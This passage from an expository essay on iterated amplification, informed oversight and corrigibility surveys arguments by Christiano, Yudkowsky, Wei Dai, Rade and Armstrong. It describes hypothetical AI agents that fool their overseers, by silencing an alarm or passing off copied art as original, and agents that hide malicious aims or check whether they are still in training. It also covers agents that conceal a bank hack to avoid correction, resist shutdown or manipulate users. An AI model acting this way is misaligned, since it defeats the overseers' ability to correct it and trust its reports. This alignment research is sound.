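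This AI plans around its user's beliefs. A reader who questioned Christiano about the example described a case without such planning. A person with an imperfect detector of network attacks tries many defences, and one of them makes the detector report "no attack" during an attack. The person concludes that this defence works and uses it much more. The reader's point was that people can make this mistake without any AI, but the case also shows how trial and error can find a flaw in a detector even when nobody is trying to fool it.

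Christiano's other example is an agent that is meant to produce original art. The overseer may be unable to evaluate a painting without knowing how the agent made it, especially which works inspired it. If the overseer rates only the finished picture, a copy of an obscure work can receive the highest rating.

If the agent looks things up in an external memory, the overseer can check which pictures it consulted. But training may have stored features of particular pictures in the agent's weights, where there is no list of sources to check. Christiano thought this case would require new techniques. Seeing everything the agent sees doesn't solve the problem either. In the network example, the overseer could observe every bit that crosses an interface and learn almost nothing, because a harmless-looking sequence of bits can do great damage.

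### What the overseer would have to know

These examples motivate the informed oversight problem. Christiano defined informed oversight as being able to figure out everything the agent knows about how good a proposed action is. In symbols, the overseer should give the reward

R(a) = E[U(a) | what the agent knows]

where a is the action, U(a) is how good it really is, and E is the average over everything that the agent's knowledge leaves open. The overseer doesn't need to know U(a) exactly. Christiano's standard was that if two outcomes earn the same expected reward, the agent should be unable to predict which one people would prefer. An agent that knows one of two paintings is a copy can predict this, so a reward based on looks alone falls short.

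The overseer also doesn't need to understand everything about how the agent works. Christiano's example was linear regression, the standard way to fit a straight line to data. He thought a fitted line probably contains no knowledge that its user lacks, even though designing the line by hand would be much harder.

An overseer can be smarter than the agent and still fail to meet the standard. Arbital's *Informed oversight* gives an example in which a strong agent B rewards a weaker agent A, which is supposed to output a uniformly random string. Instead, A picks a random x, puts 111 in front of it and outputs O(111x), where O is a function whose outputs look random. B sees only the string and can't tell the difference. If x is 100 bits long, B might have to try up to 2¹⁰⁰ values to find the one A used, whereas A computed O just once. A has this advantage because it made the string.

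A trained agent has a similar advantage because it has absorbed patterns from all its training data. The questioner suggested giving the overseer access to the same data. Christiano replied that this is a reason to think the problem isn't obviously impossible, but that nothing guarantees the overseer would learn everything the agent learned from the data.

B could also look at A's thought process. As Arbital noted, B could then use all of A's information, but B would have to understand something about A's mental architecture. Asking the agent to explain itself avoids this requirement, and Christiano raised the possibility of paying the agent for good explanations. The agent would choose an action a and an explanation e to maximise

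V(a, e) + I(e, a)

where V is the overseer's rating and I measures how informative the explanation is about the action. Saunders, in *Informed Oversight through Generalizing Explanations*, pointed out that this fails when a good explanation lowers the rating. Suppose a copied painting earns 10 points if the agent says nothing about its source and 2 if it names the source, and a full explanation earns a bonus of 3. Silence then earns 10 points and honesty earns 5. A bonus of 9 would fix this case, but the designers would have to know how much the agent stood to gain by keeping quiet.

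Another attempted remedy is to make the penalty for copying large enough to deter it even though the overseer will usually miss it. Saunders, in *Improbable Oversight, An Attempt at Informed Oversight*, assumed that the designers can describe a set of hints that always includes at least one that would expose the concealment. For an agent that writes from a library of sources, a hint might be the title of one source to compare with the agent's text. If the library holds a million sources and the agent copied from one, a random hint has a one-in-a-million chance of exposing the copying. The penalty would then have to exceed a million points to outweigh a gain of one point from copying.

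The agent might never incur such a penalty in training, so it would have to understand the reward scheme correctly without experiencing one. Saunders listed this among the assumptions. The designers would also need a good estimate of the chance of detection.

### Rejecting what the overseer doesn't understand

The questioner proposed a simpler rule, that the overseer should give an action a low rating if it can't see why the action is good. This would limit the agent to the overseer's level for now, but the next amplification would raise that level.

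Christiano answered that some useful actions would remain unavailable. An action X may produce good results for reasons that are very hard to discover. He thought that relying on such unexplained regularities might be an important part of how people act intelligently. An overseer who rejects X until someone can explain it may have to wait for a much more capable agent. By then there will be a more sophisticated action Y, which works for reasons that only a still more capable agent could explain.

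In another of Christiano's examples, an AI proposes a design for a particle accelerator and supports it with a physics argument that people can't understand. They can either approve the design and see whether it works, or refuse and permanently give up a large range of things the AI could do for them. He was reluctant to give these up because he wanted the scheme to perform about as well as unsafe methods. If it performed much worse, competition would push people towards those methods.

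But accepting X because it seems to have worked brings back the original problem, since the agent may know that the results only looked good. The AI that silences the alarm, for example, also has an excellent record. The overseer also can't neatly separate actions it understands from actions it doesn't because, as Christiano pointed out, any real action has many consequences that people understand and many that they don't.

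The questioner then suggested that the overseer rate each action as if it had been the overseer's own idea. The overseer would sometimes approve something harmful, but people make mistakes with their own ideas too. Christiano thought the cases were different because people who make a sophisticated decision themselves usually understand why it works, unless they were lucky or found it with a very powerful search. (He considered such searches frightening for the same reason as trained agents.) An overseer who rates someone else's proposal may not understand why it works.

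Some of the danger depends on when the overseer gives the rating. If the overseer rates an action on its foreseeable consequences, before seeing any results, the agent gains nothing by tampering with the evidence later. A more recent training method called MONA, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", takes this approach by giving each step credit for where the overseer expects it to lead, with no credit added for later results. David Lindner, one of its developers, told the podcast AXRP (2025) that the aim was to prevent bad behaviour even when people don't notice it.

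This seems to be an improvement in the alarm example, because the AI would have to convince the overseer in advance that disabling the alarm was a good idea. But the agent can still benefit from looking good when the overseer rates it. One reader of the MONA work imagined that such an agent might end up picking whatever the overseer would have picked, useful actions the overseer wouldn't have thought of, or actions that seem impressive but are useless.

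Foresight also depends on past results. Christiano noted that an overseer often expects X to go well because things like X have gone well before. Those earlier results may only have looked successful, but an overseer who stopped reasoning this way would again become much less capable.

### Does imitation avoid the problem?

An agent trained by imitation has no rating to maximize, so the questioner asked why anyone would use reward at all. People usually train on reward because they have no demonstrations, because ratings are cheaper to collect, or because they want the agent to surpass the demonstrator. In iterated amplification, the team can demonstrate answers at the level the designers want, so none of these reasons seemed to apply.

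The reply was that reward may work better, because an agent may find it much easier to produce something the overseer approves of than to reproduce what the overseer would do. Imitation can also set the wrong target for an agent whose abilities differ from the demonstrator's. A robot with a slow arm might copy the way a person catches a falling cup and miss it, when it could have put a cushion underneath. Similarly, a fast distilled agent may lack the capacity or the training data to follow a slow team's method. Ought moved its experiments from splitting up the work of answering to splitting up the work of evaluating answers, which corresponds to distillation by reward.

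Christiano thought imitation would remove part of the need for informed oversight. The training signal no longer depends on a rating, so the overseer doesn't need informed oversight to get outer alignment right. But the designers still have to find out what objective the imitating agent has learned, and he thought they would need informed oversight for that.

In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter argue that advanced imitation learners would probably not cause human extinction. They reply to six arguments to the contrary, most of which involve a hypothetical subroutine inside the imitator. But an imitator can avoid causing extinction and still give answers that only look good. In iterated amplification, the agent also imitates a team made up largely of AI copies, so its safety depends on what the team does.

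The team may search for answers that H will like. One participant in the discussion described an amplified system that searches very widely and finds an answer that looks good but is bad. The next agent then learns by imitation to give that answer. It has to find such answers with far less computation than the search used, so it must learn some facts about what distinguishes them. If the overseer could recover those facts, they might show that the answer was bad.

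The risk grows with the size of the search. Let q be the chance that a random candidate is a bad answer that H would rank above every good one. The chance of finding at least one such answer among N candidates is

1 − (1 − q)ᴺ

If q is one in a thousand, this comes to about 1% for ten candidates, 10% for a hundred and 63% for a thousand. A distilled agent that perfectly imitated the thousand-candidate team would give a misleading answer most of the time, although each candidate was very likely harmless.

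The team could search less, but Christiano thought that trying many actions and choosing the highest-scoring one was too good a method to give up if the scheme was to be competitive. He concluded that even designers who use imitation need an evaluation that is hard to fool. The other side of this exchange argued that a search by the overseer is at least safer than a search by the training process. The overseer knows the particular situation, so it can limit the number of candidates and avoid the kinds that are likely to exploit a flaw in the evaluation, whereas the designers have to fix the safeguards on training in advance for every situation.

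That seems right, but an overseer can avoid only the flaws it suspects. Designers could also combine the methods by training the agent on reward while penalising it for moving far from what an imitator would do. Christiano called such solutions tricky but maybe helpful.

### When the agent isn't thinking about the overseer

Christiano's main hope for protecting the evaluation was that the overseer would be smarter than the agent and could see some of the agent's thinking. If the agent looked for a way to fool the overseer, the overseer could watch it choose a method and prepare for that method.

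A critic objected that the agent may not be looking for weaknesses in the overseer at all. Training reinforces whatever earns high ratings, including a line of thought on an unrelated topic that happens to trigger a flaw in the evaluation. Suppose that the overseer, H, gives higher marks for no good reason to transit reports that open with the history of the city's trams. After enough training, the agent opens every report that way. An inspector who read its thoughts would find a lot about trams and nothing about H. The search for a weakness happened through thousands of updates to the network, so the agent's reasoning need not contain any trace of it.

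The critic suggested classing this as an outer alignment problem, since the agent does what the ratings rewarded. Removing bad intentions from the agent therefore wouldn't solve it. In another exchange, one participant imagined an agent that searches for plans that serve a hidden, malicious aim and also look good to the overseer. The questioner replied that further training should favour a similar agent that cares a little more about looking good and a little less about the hidden aim, until the aim disappeared. The participant agreed in theory but said that training doesn't guarantee this in practice. Even if training did remove the hidden aim, the resulting agent would care only about looking good to the overseer, which is the proxy objective.

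Another researcher answered the critic by proposing to inspect the history of training as well as the finished agent. Let Mᵢ be the model after training step i, and suppose a harmful habit takes at least r steps to form. A team built from Mᵢ could examine the models from Mᵢ₊₁ to Mᵢ₊ᵣ₋₁ for signs of the habit and restart training from just before it appeared. If the team couldn't tell whether a model was acceptable, the designers could train the model to be more transparent.

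In the tram example, an inspector would see tram openings become more common as ratings rose, a trend that no single chain of thought would reveal. But the inspector would still have to realise that the openings don't make the reports better. The researcher admitted that it was still a very open question what it means to look for attacks and how to be confident of catching them.

The proposal also assumes that training changes models slowly and continuously, so that some earlier model, once amplified, can always judge the current one. The researcher thought this would probably remain true. The critic was less sure, because people improving something in small steps sometimes see where the steps are heading and jump ahead, and a future training method might make similar jumps.

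### What the generator knows, the evaluator must know

*Amplification Discussion Notes* summarizes an online chat between Christiano, Wei Dai, Andreas Stuhlmüller and one other participant. The participants split creative problem-solving into generating solutions and evaluating them. One way to make the generator safer is to have it propose only the sort of solution a person might propose. Christiano thought this could make malign proposals much rarer but couldn't eliminate them, and he saw no good way to avoid needing a secure evaluation.

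Christiano wanted the evaluator to know about anything bad in a solution that the process designing it knows about. If the designing process doesn't know, he didn't count the solution as malign. For example, an AI that has silenced an alarm knows that the alarm's silence doesn't show that things are safe, so the evaluator must know this too. He stated this condition for the limiting case of unlimited capability. In practice, he added, the designers must also ensure that the evaluating model outperforms the generating model.

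Another participant in the chat raised a difficulty. As the generator slowly gets smarter, it may start to favour solutions that fit some rule of thumb before it understands why they do well. If the reason involves a harmful side effect, the generator would for a time be exploiting that effect without either it or the evaluator knowing.

Christiano replied that if neither of them knows about a side effect, it can't easily lead to higher evaluations. He agreed that this sometimes happens but was willing to accept such cases as "honest mistakes", none of which he thought posed an existential risk. He didn't think amplification was supposed to solve problems that a human assistant trying their best could just as easily run into. People could give an aligned AI the same advice that would help the human avoid those problems.

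The tram openings would count as an honest mistake under Christiano's condition, because nobody knows that anything is wrong. So would the spread of the persuasive approach through Armstrong's copies, at least until some copy understood why it worked. Christiano's claim that honest mistakes rarely raise evaluations seems less secure when training compares a very large number of answers over many rounds. Even a small, accidental advantage then has time to spread, so it matters a lot how bad honest mistakes can get.

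*Amplification Discussion Notes* records two worries about this. An AI might build an unaligned AI before it is smart enough to realise it should be careful. Mistakes might also compound, though Christiano expected a corrigible AI to help people correct them as they arose. The notes call that plausible but find no strong reason to believe it will happen, or that people could tell whether it had.

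## Learning to behave corrigibly without being corrigible

Christiano could accept many honest mistakes because he expected a corrigible AI to help people find and fix them. But each new agent has to learn corrigibility through distillation, like everything else. Suppose H always tells the user about doubtful assumptions and stops working when the user asks. An agent can learn to do both on the training questions and still lack whatever made H do them.

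### Why the scheme aims at corrigibility

"Corrigible" originally had a narrower meaning. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares recall in *"Intelligent" (Usually) Implies "Incorrigible"*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that in 2014 they proposed looking for ways to make highly capable AIs corrigible. They worried that an AI with almost any goal has a reason to avoid shutdown, since it can't achieve the goal once it's switched off. The wiki entry *Corrigibility* defines a corrigible agent as one that doesn't interfere with people's attempts to correct it, and treats active help, such as rebuilding a broken shutdown button, as a stronger form of corrigibility.

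Christiano's essay *Corrigibility* (2017) uses the word much more broadly. He wanted AI systems that would help him find out whether he built the right AI and correct any mistakes. They should also keep him informed about what they are doing, help him clarify his preferences, and leave him in effective control of his resources.

*Paul's research agenda FAQ* (2018), by Alex Zhu, explains why Christiano preferred corrigibility to teaching the agent everything people value and letting it pursue that. The nuances of human values are hard to learn, but it is easy to learn that people would strongly disapprove of attempts to kill or manipulate them. Christiano endorsed the FAQ as a reasonable representation of his views.

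Zhu also considered what happens over many rounds. If H asks an assistant to check that things are going as planned, that assistant asks another, and so on, the hundredth assistant will probably be working from a badly distorted version of what H cares about. Zhu accepted this, so the scheme is meant to preserve both alignment and extreme caution about whether the agent is aligned. A cautious agent asks the overseer when it isn't sure what people would approve of, and the copies of the AI in the overseer ask H if they aren't sure either.

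Christiano expected act-based agents, which act on the user's short-term preferences, to be corrigible. One of those preferences is to be able to switch the agent off, so the agent turns off when the user presses the button, without the designers having to balance any incentives. He thought such preferences were easy to predict. An agent that is considering an action precisely because it would thwart the user's attempts at correction should be able to predict easily that the user would object.

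One can like this goal and still doubt the training method. Steven Byrnes (2026), in *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics*, separates two foundations of Christiano's work: the hope for such agents and the algorithms of iterated amplification. Byrnes has always been sceptical of the algorithms.

### Why small errors seemed tolerable

An agent can pursue the user's long-term values as it understands them, and accept correction only because this usually serves those values. If it has slightly misjudged what the user wants, it has a reason to resist correction when its version of those values conflicts with the user's, because correction would stop it from getting what it values. Christiano thought that even a slight divergence would make such an agent and its overseer adversaries.

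The second agent tries to act on the user's current preferences. It has them slightly wrong too, but it knows the user would want the error fixed, so it helps to fix it. The designers therefore don't need to get the agent exactly right at first, because many slightly wrong agents will move towards what the designers want (Christiano called this a broad basin of attraction).

These two agents may behave identically until their first serious disagreement with the user. If all the training questions come before that disagreement, the first agent receives the maximum score for corrigibility.

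Christiano conceded that if an agent has to learn corrigible reasoning, the learning can fail on unusual inputs, as any learning can. So learned corrigibility isn't adequate protection against such failures. According to Zhu's FAQ, Christiano would be far more pessimistic about the whole agenda if corrigibility couldn't be learned safely.

Jeremy Gillen pointed out in *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss* that the original version of corrigibility has no basin of attraction around corrigibility itself. That version only lets engineers keep improving the agent's other properties. The tolerance for errors in corrigibility therefore depends on Christiano's version, in which the agent wants to become more helpful.

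### Reasons the agent doesn't see

Luca Rade argued that iterated amplification would fail to produce a corrigible agent even if H behaved corrigibly without error, the copies couldn't coordinate, someone had solved informed oversight, and voting among copies worked as intended.

In Rade's argument, A[n+1] trains on what H and the copies of A[n] do, but it has no access to H's memories, by which he meant all the information H had before training began. When H acts on a memory, the agent has to explain the action using the information it has, so it will attribute H's choice to the wrong cause.

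Suppose H answers questions about transit for a city council that has made promises to certain neighbourhoods. H remembers the promises and asks the user before recommending any change that affects one. These neighbourhoods happen to lie along the harbour, so 95% of the training questions that mention a ferry involve a promise, compared with 5% of the rest. The training data contain the questions and H's actions, but not the promises. The most accurate prediction the agent can make is

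P(a | x) = Σₘ P(m | x) P(a | x, m)

where x is the question, a is H's action and m is what H remembers. The sum runs over everything H might be remembering. It shows that H asks the user in 95% of the ferry questions and 5% of the others. An agent that simply asks whenever it sees the word "ferry" agrees with H on 95% of the training questions, and seems admirably careful about consulting people. In a city with no ferries, it never asks.

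Christiano regarded this as a general problem of learning, not a fault of his scheme. Rade disagreed, because people can learn how someone else makes decisions without having that person's memories. He thought the problem arises only in training methods that don't draw information directly from a person and adapt to it. The objection to the scheme seems weaker if the agent can ask H for reasons, or if H writes them down. "I'm asking because of the promise" would settle the ferry case, but this wouldn't help with reasons that H can't state.

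### Behaviour and concept

Rade concluded that the agent can extract corrigible behaviour from its training data but not the concept of corrigibility. It will approximate the behaviour, perhaps extremely well, but the approximation may fail when the context changes drastically. He thought this alone would probably not be a problem, because agents that approximate corrigibility well could detect all but the tiniest deviations. His argument therefore also depends on small, undetected errors multiplying from round to round.

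His argument assumes an agent that starts with no concept of keeping a person in control. That fits a scheme whose first agent is an untrained network, but an agent that had already learned from a great deal of human writing would probably have some version of the concept. It still might not act on it, because following the ferry rule might be enough to earn full marks.

Christiano gave a reason to think an agent may not need such a concept. Another critic had argued that people can't define corrigibility well without first understanding agency, and so shouldn't expect to teach it through labelled examples. Christiano replied that you can build an object that the wind will push without giving the object a definition of wind, as long as you know enough about wind to design a sail.

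The analogy seems fair, but it requires the designer to know which conditions the sail will meet. Wind behaves much the same everywhere, whereas a more capable agent may take control away from a user in ways its designers never considered.

### When the world stops matching the training data

Rade's last argument would apply even to an agent that had learned its task thoroughly. Nobody can predict a city's traffic from the laws of physics, so an agent has to rely on rougher patterns that usually connect actions with results. Unlike those laws, the patterns can change, sometimes quickly, and an action that used to be safe may then be catastrophic.

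For example, an agent may learn to send the user a summary and wait for the reply "go ahead". During training, that reply means the user has read the summary. Later, users install software that answers routine messages automatically. The agent still waits for permission, but the user no longer controls what it does. Rade thought that only an agent with the concept of corrigibility could adapt to such a change, and that teaching the concept might be as hard as teaching human values.

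Christiano's answer to changing conditions, given in his exchange with Yudkowsky, was to keep training. If new kinds of input start to appear, the designers can train on those, and so on until the agent's performance settles. He thought the evidence so far was consistent with neural networks satisfying what theorists call an online regret bound. Regret is how much worse the changing agent does over T questions than the best fixed agent would have done:

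Regret(T) = Σₜ ℓₜ(πₜ) − min_π Σₜ ℓₜ(π)

Here πₜ is the agent's policy at question t, ℓₜ is the loss on that question, and both sums run from 1 to T. A regret bound limits how fast this total can grow. If each error adds 1 to the loss and regret grows as the square root of T, the agent makes about 100 extra errors in the first 10,000 questions and 1,000 in the first million. The rate of extra errors falls from 1% to 0.1%, but their number keeps rising.

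This is a good answer for mistakes that people can undo, because the designers can notice the automatic replies, add examples and train again. But Christiano said that the harder problem is a model that fails by dismantling the mechanism meant to correct the failure. A thousand errors in a million questions is too many if one of them dismantles that mechanism.

### Training delivers roughly the right function

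Yudkowsky doubted that supervised learning would produce even the intended behaviour. He said that training for X produces something that mostly conforms to X but has many strange exceptions, which he called squiggles. His evidence was adversarial examples, inputs that look ordinary to a person but make a network give a badly wrong answer. He didn't expect any realistic amount of extra computing power to remove the squiggles. He also treated natural selection as a warning, because it selected for reproductive success and produced people who want many other things.

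Squiggles matter more in a capable agent because it will search for effective actions. Those actions are unusual, so the search can take the agent to inputs that the training data didn't cover.

Christiano agreed that an agent trained only on normal inputs would do badly on strange ones. But he planned to train it on the strange inputs it produces, and to repeat this as those inputs change. For adversarial examples, he guessed that a network needs more capacity and data to be right about every altered picture than about most of them. He expected training on altered pictures to work if the network had enough of both.

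They also disagreed about how much work this would take. Yudkowsky didn't believe that a complicated recursive scheme could become reliable with only about six months of extra work. Christiano answered that the work could proceed alongside the development of AI, with many experiments on small systems whose failures would do little harm. He compared it to writing a cryptography library, which takes a lot of effort at first but then lets users protect against faster computers by raising a security setting. He thought there was more than a one-in-three chance that alignment is that sort of task, and understood Yudkowsky to be over 90% confident that it isn't.

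### X and only X

In an exchange published by MIRI, the research institute he co-founded, Yudkowsky also objects that training a system for X, an easily tested property, does not ensure that it does X and only X, which is what its designers want. For example, designers can easily test whether a program solves a Rubik's Cube by running it, checking the result and counting the moves. But the program may also manipulate the computer's memory to send mobile phone signals.

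Corrigibility has the same problem. Designers can test whether an agent answers questions about its work and stops on request, but it is much harder to test whether the agent reduces the user's control in other ways.

Yudkowsky thought that exact imitation of a person would avoid the problem, because the output would have only the properties the person's output has. He considered this a new idea in Christiano's work. However, exact imitation takes more ability than doing the task itself. For example, it is easier to build a program that beats the Go master Shusaku than one whose games a scholar couldn't distinguish from Shusaku's.

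The safety of an inexact imitation depends on the kind of error it makes. An agent that behaved exactly like Christiano with five fewer IQ points would be fairly safe, and Yudkowsky would trust it not to hide a transmitter in a cube solver. But an agent that people merely can't distinguish from a person could do any harm that people can't detect.

He also estimated the cost of telling a faithful imitator from a very slightly unfaithful one. Suppose a task offers a billion opportunities to send a harmful message, and the unfaithful imitator takes each with a probability of one in a million. It will send about a thousand harmful messages. To make room for them, it has to reduce the probability of everything else by a factor of 0.999999. A comparison with what a real person does therefore changes the odds that it is the faithful one very little:

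odds after N comparisons = 0.999999ᴺ × starting odds

A million comparisons reduce the odds to about 37% of their starting value, and about seven million reduce them to a thousandth. In Yudkowsky's version, each comparison takes a person a day of thought, so seven million would take roughly 19,000 years of work. Christiano's best guess was that a cleverer method would need only a small, fixed number of comparisons for each bad imitator, though he had become pessimistic for other reasons about checking many imitators against one another.

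Christiano agreed that nobody could rely on perfect imitation, and said his scheme didn't. He was counting on informed oversight to catch harmful side effects, and on other techniques to find situations in which the agent would behave badly. The imitations could then "mess up all over the place" without pursuing anything harmful. He added that if either part proved impossible, he would be largely convinced that his approach was doomed.

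### Deference and the number 51

Yudkowsky suspected that corrigibility has a core that is simpler than all of human value, but he thought supervised learning was very unlikely to find it. He compared the task to building a superintelligence that believes 51 is prime, acts on that belief even when doing so puts it at a disadvantage, never learns to work around it, and has no other defects. He expected that a fairly simple design with these properties exists. But 51 is 3 × 17, and nearly everything else a capable mind learns about arithmetic would push it towards noticing this. Training it on examples in which people labelled what they thought would follow if 51 were prime would do little to prevent that.

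He saw deference as a similarly unnatural pattern, because almost any detailed way of thinking leads away from it. He imagined people who greatly respect a bizarre alien that eats babies, and who learned as children to obey it. They would still think in their own way. If they became much more intelligent and worked out what their own thoughts implied, they would not end up obeying the alien, however much they respected it.

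The comparison with false arithmetic seems strongest for an agent with aims of its own. Such an agent will keep finding situations in which deferring works against those aims, just as someone who believes 51 is prime keeps finding sums that come out wrong. An act-based agent that wants only what the user would currently approve of gives up nothing by deferring. Christiano therefore expected corrigibility to shape how the agent reasons, instead of being a principle that it thinks about and might reconsider once it is smarter. But distillation may produce an agent that has picked up another aim along with corrigible behaviour, and Yudkowsky's argument would then apply in full.

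### Christiano's three questions

Christiano replied that the discussion had mixed up three questions:

1. Can designers combine several agents into a stronger one without introducing new incorrigible optimisation, meaning a search for results that works against the user's control?
2. How much bigger does a model have to be if it must behave corrigibly on every input as well as do its task well?
3. If designers train a model to be corrigible in one situation, how likely is it to remain corrigible in a new one?

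He thought Yudkowsky was mostly imagining the third question, and said that he didn't care about it. He hadn't seriously discussed relying on that mechanism in more than four years. When a reader later asked why, he said "don't care" was much too strong. He was interested in how corrigibility carries over to new situations, which matters for many other approaches. But his own agenda tried to solve alignment under considerably more pessimistic assumptions, so it couldn't count on corrigibility carrying over.

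The agenda instead makes acceptable behaviour on every input a condition of training. The overseer looks for inputs on which the agent would behave unacceptably, and training continues until a sufficiently strong search finds none. If that works, the designers no longer have to guess what the agent will do somewhere new, because the search has already covered it. Question 2 then asks what the condition costs:

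C = N_both / N_task

N_task is the size of the smallest model that does the task well, and N_both is the size of the smallest model that also behaves acceptably on every input. If C is 1.1, safe developers need models that are 10% larger. If it is 1,000, almost nobody will pay for safety. (In the exchange with Yudkowsky, Christiano wrote that even a tenfold slowdown would almost certainly be too much.)

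He hoped that C would be small because acceptable behaviour asks for much less than good behaviour. It only rules out failures from which people could never recover, even if they happened in the laboratory. Where exactly an action becomes harmful may be complicated, but an agent doesn't need to know this if it keeps a wide margin. One of Christiano's critics expressed this kind of objective in a formula:

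V(π) = E[f(x, π(x))] − maxₓ c(x, π(x))

The first term is the average performance of policy π, and the second is the worst catastrophe it would cause on any input. Suppose f runs from 0 to 1, and c is 0 for acceptable behaviour and 100 for a catastrophe. An agent that averages 0.99 but would cause a catastrophe on one input in a billion scores −99.01, while an agent that averages 0.95 and never causes one scores 0.95. Ordinary training on average performance would select the first agent.

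The same critic doubted that designers can treat catastrophe as a separate part of the problem. For an AI used to prevent nuclear war, for example, avoiding catastrophe is part of all its reasoning. Many small, individually acceptable decisions may also go wrong together because they rely on the same mistaken model. The formula adds up performance one decision at a time, but a single wrong character can crash a whole program. Christiano answered that the second term was meant to keep a few rare decisions from mattering so much that average performance became useless as a guide, not to fix this problem. He accepted that the agent wouldn't be the best possible one by the overseer's values, and focused on the failures he counted as failures of alignment.

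His reply answers an objection based only on corrigible behaviour failing to carry over. In the ferry example, a search that included cities without ferries would expose the agent's rule, and the designers could train it away. The reply also weakens the objection about squiggles, since an agent can have many squiggles as long as none leads to disaster.

But it makes everything depend on the search. The critic who had raised the issue of agency imagined an agent that spends 99% of its thinking on doing what a corrigible agent would do, and the other 1% on working out whether it is still in training and whether to turn on its users. Christiano agreed that such techniques always have to deal with this threat, and disagreed only that stopping it would require a complete understanding of the agent's thinking. Solving X-and-only-X likewise depends on what the overseer and the search can detect.

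The argument about the number 51 can still be read as a claim about C. The same critic thought that being corrigible on every input while doing difficult tasks well would be about as hard to learn as believing that 51 is prime, in which case C would be enormous. Christiano had no measurement to answer this with, and a neighbouring research programme still offers little evidence. Max Harms, who wants to make corrigibility an AI's only goal, said in an interview with Robert Wiblin recorded in October 2025 that essentially no empirical work had followed from his proposal.

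### What small pieces leave out

Wei Dai's doubts in *Can corrigibility be learned safely?* (2018) mainly concern the first of Christiano's questions. He began with translation. A good translator knows far more about two languages than they can explain, and uses this knowledge when reading a whole sentence in context. If they receive only separate words or phrases, they lose access to much of it.

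He thought corrigibility might depend on the same sort of knowledge. He noticed that when he tries to be corrigible, he builds a model of the user from everything he knows about people and uses it to understand the request. He then looks for an action that balances the request against the user's values and, most importantly, keeps the user in control. He couldn't say exactly how he does most of this.

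The scheme may nevertheless have to divide tasks into very small pieces, because a short input is less likely to contain something that manipulates H and because some tasks are too complex for a person to take in at once. Christiano accepted that this creates an "impoverished overseer", who can respond only to the most common queries and so loses some abilities. Wei Dai expected such an overseer to take language too literally and to misread requests without realising it. Rade worried that the agent doesn't see H's reasons, but on this account even H may be unable to use them.

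The AI could learn these things later from outside sources, such as by reading books or asking other people. But Wei Dai saw the same dilemma there. Large pieces of information might corrupt the person supplying them, and small ones would leave out what the AI needs. He concluded that corrigibility can't be learned safely, or at least that it wasn't clear to him how it could be.

Christiano answered by separating incorrigible actions from incompetent ones. In Wei Dai's example, a user asks an AI to make some money, and it hacks into a bank without leaving a trace, not knowing that this is against the user's morals. Christiano counted this as a failure of competence that a capable agent could easily avoid. Hiding the hack to avoid being corrected by the user would be incorrigible. He thought designers could prevent incorrigible actions more reliably than incompetent ones, because an AI has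 to do something specific to undermine the user and can't do so through ignorance alone.

The distinction answers part of the objection, because an overly literal agent may be useless and still leave its user in control. But a corrigible agent also has to be competent enough to notice when it needs correction, and Christiano agreed that Wei Dai's concerns were most relevant to this requirement. One commenter suspected that overseers who see a lot would be competent but might become incorrigible, while overseers who see very little would have the opposite problem. The commenter didn't know whether overseers in between would be competent and corrigible enough.

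The choice of subquestions can introduce incorrigible optimisation even if every copy is trying to help. Suppose H asks one copy what the user values and then asks another what behaviour is best according to those values. The second copy will treat the first one's guess as the final standard. It has no reason to learn more about what the user wants, and may find that the best plan by that standard prevents the user from interfering.

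Christiano recommended that H ask what to do given that its view of the user's values is only a best guess. Even when the user just wants toast, H shouldn't ask for the fastest way to make it without also asking about the drawbacks. He thought it looked possible to carry the desire to be corrigible through every subquestion this way, but he wasn't sure, and he didn't know exactly what the overseer should do. The agent trained on these exchanges would have to learn the same caution, although leaving it out wouldn't change most answers.

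### Whose control, and over what?

In *The limits of corrigibility* (2018), Armstrong questioned whether corrigibility is a definite property that an agent could learn. He imagined a valet to an ageing billionaire who is deciding how to divide his money among his grandnephews. The billionaire asks for the family photo albums but won't have time to look through them all. A valet who puts flattering pictures of one grandnephew on top is plainly manipulating him. A corrigible valet would choose a representative selection, or ask what the billionaire wants to judge by.

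Suppose the billionaire says he cares only about kindness, but the valet knows that he also values flattery and would admit it if gently coaxed. It isn't clear whether the valet should coax him. Or suppose the billionaire is becoming senile and wants to decide as he would have in his prime, but misremembers what he was like then. The valet could keep the present man in control, or the man he used to be, or the man he thinks he used to be.

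Armstrong thought an AI could learn to avoid recognisable methods of manipulation, such as threats and tricks. But this achieves nothing if the AI can still convince anyone of anything in a pleasant one-hour conversation. He concluded that one has to judge corrigibility by its outcome, comparing the beliefs and values a person ends up with to those they should have ended up with. An AI that can make this comparison has already done almost all the work of learning human values, so corrigibility adds little. Armstrong still saw a use for weaker forms of corrigibility while people are working out what they value.

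Christiano replied that he would object to an AI trying to make him value something without his knowledge, however pleasant the conversation. He could ask the AI what it is trying to achieve and follow up on its answer. Either the AI would tell him, and he could correct it, or it would have to construct an elaborate set of lies, which is a much more blatant failure. He hoped that a sequence of such tests could provide a definition with no borderline cases.

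Armstrong pointed out that the valet could answer, "Allow you to write your will to the best of your abilities", without lying. Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, also judged corrigibility by motive. An AI that steers a donor towards charities with low administrative costs is corrigible if it does so because the donor is frugal, but incorrigible if it does so because such charities are easier for the AI to evaluate. He agreed that it would be hard to test for this. The donor would hear the same advice in both cases, so an overseer who rated only the conversation would not train the agent to have one motive rather than the other.

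Wei Dai described a harder case in which the AI has no bad motive. It tells the user honestly that it wants to discuss a moral question and presents arguments on both sides. But its understanding of moral philosophy is biased, and it has learned to present arguments so clearly that they are also very persuasive. The user can ask any number of questions, receive honest answers and still end up convinced of something false. If the AI then defers to the user's new view, nothing leads it back towards the original one.

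Christiano accepted this and said that the AI should defer to the current user. He wanted an AI that helps people in the way they want, and didn't expect it to rule out moral error. His position doesn't require a corrigible agent to already know human values, but it leaves the gradual shaping of those values as a separate problem, which he considered much less important than alignment. Wei Dai wanted it treated as a problem in its own right. He asked for an AI at least as competent in moral philosophy as in persuasion, and didn't think that was too much to ask.

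## Experiments that ran the scheme on small tasks

Most of the objections so far are based on hypothetical agents. In 2018, Christiano and colleagues ran iterated amplification on five kinds of puzzle that a computer can solve exactly. Richard Möhn, an independent researcher, later began to test how well it works when the overseer makes mistakes.

### Five puzzles and a program in place of H

No person took part in the 2018 experiments. A short program played H, so the "human data" was really the number of times the researchers called this program:

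| Puzzle | What the agent has to work out | How H splits the question | Calls to H |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation powering | Where an item ends up when the same shuffle happens k times | Ask about half as many shuffles, twice | 7,000 |
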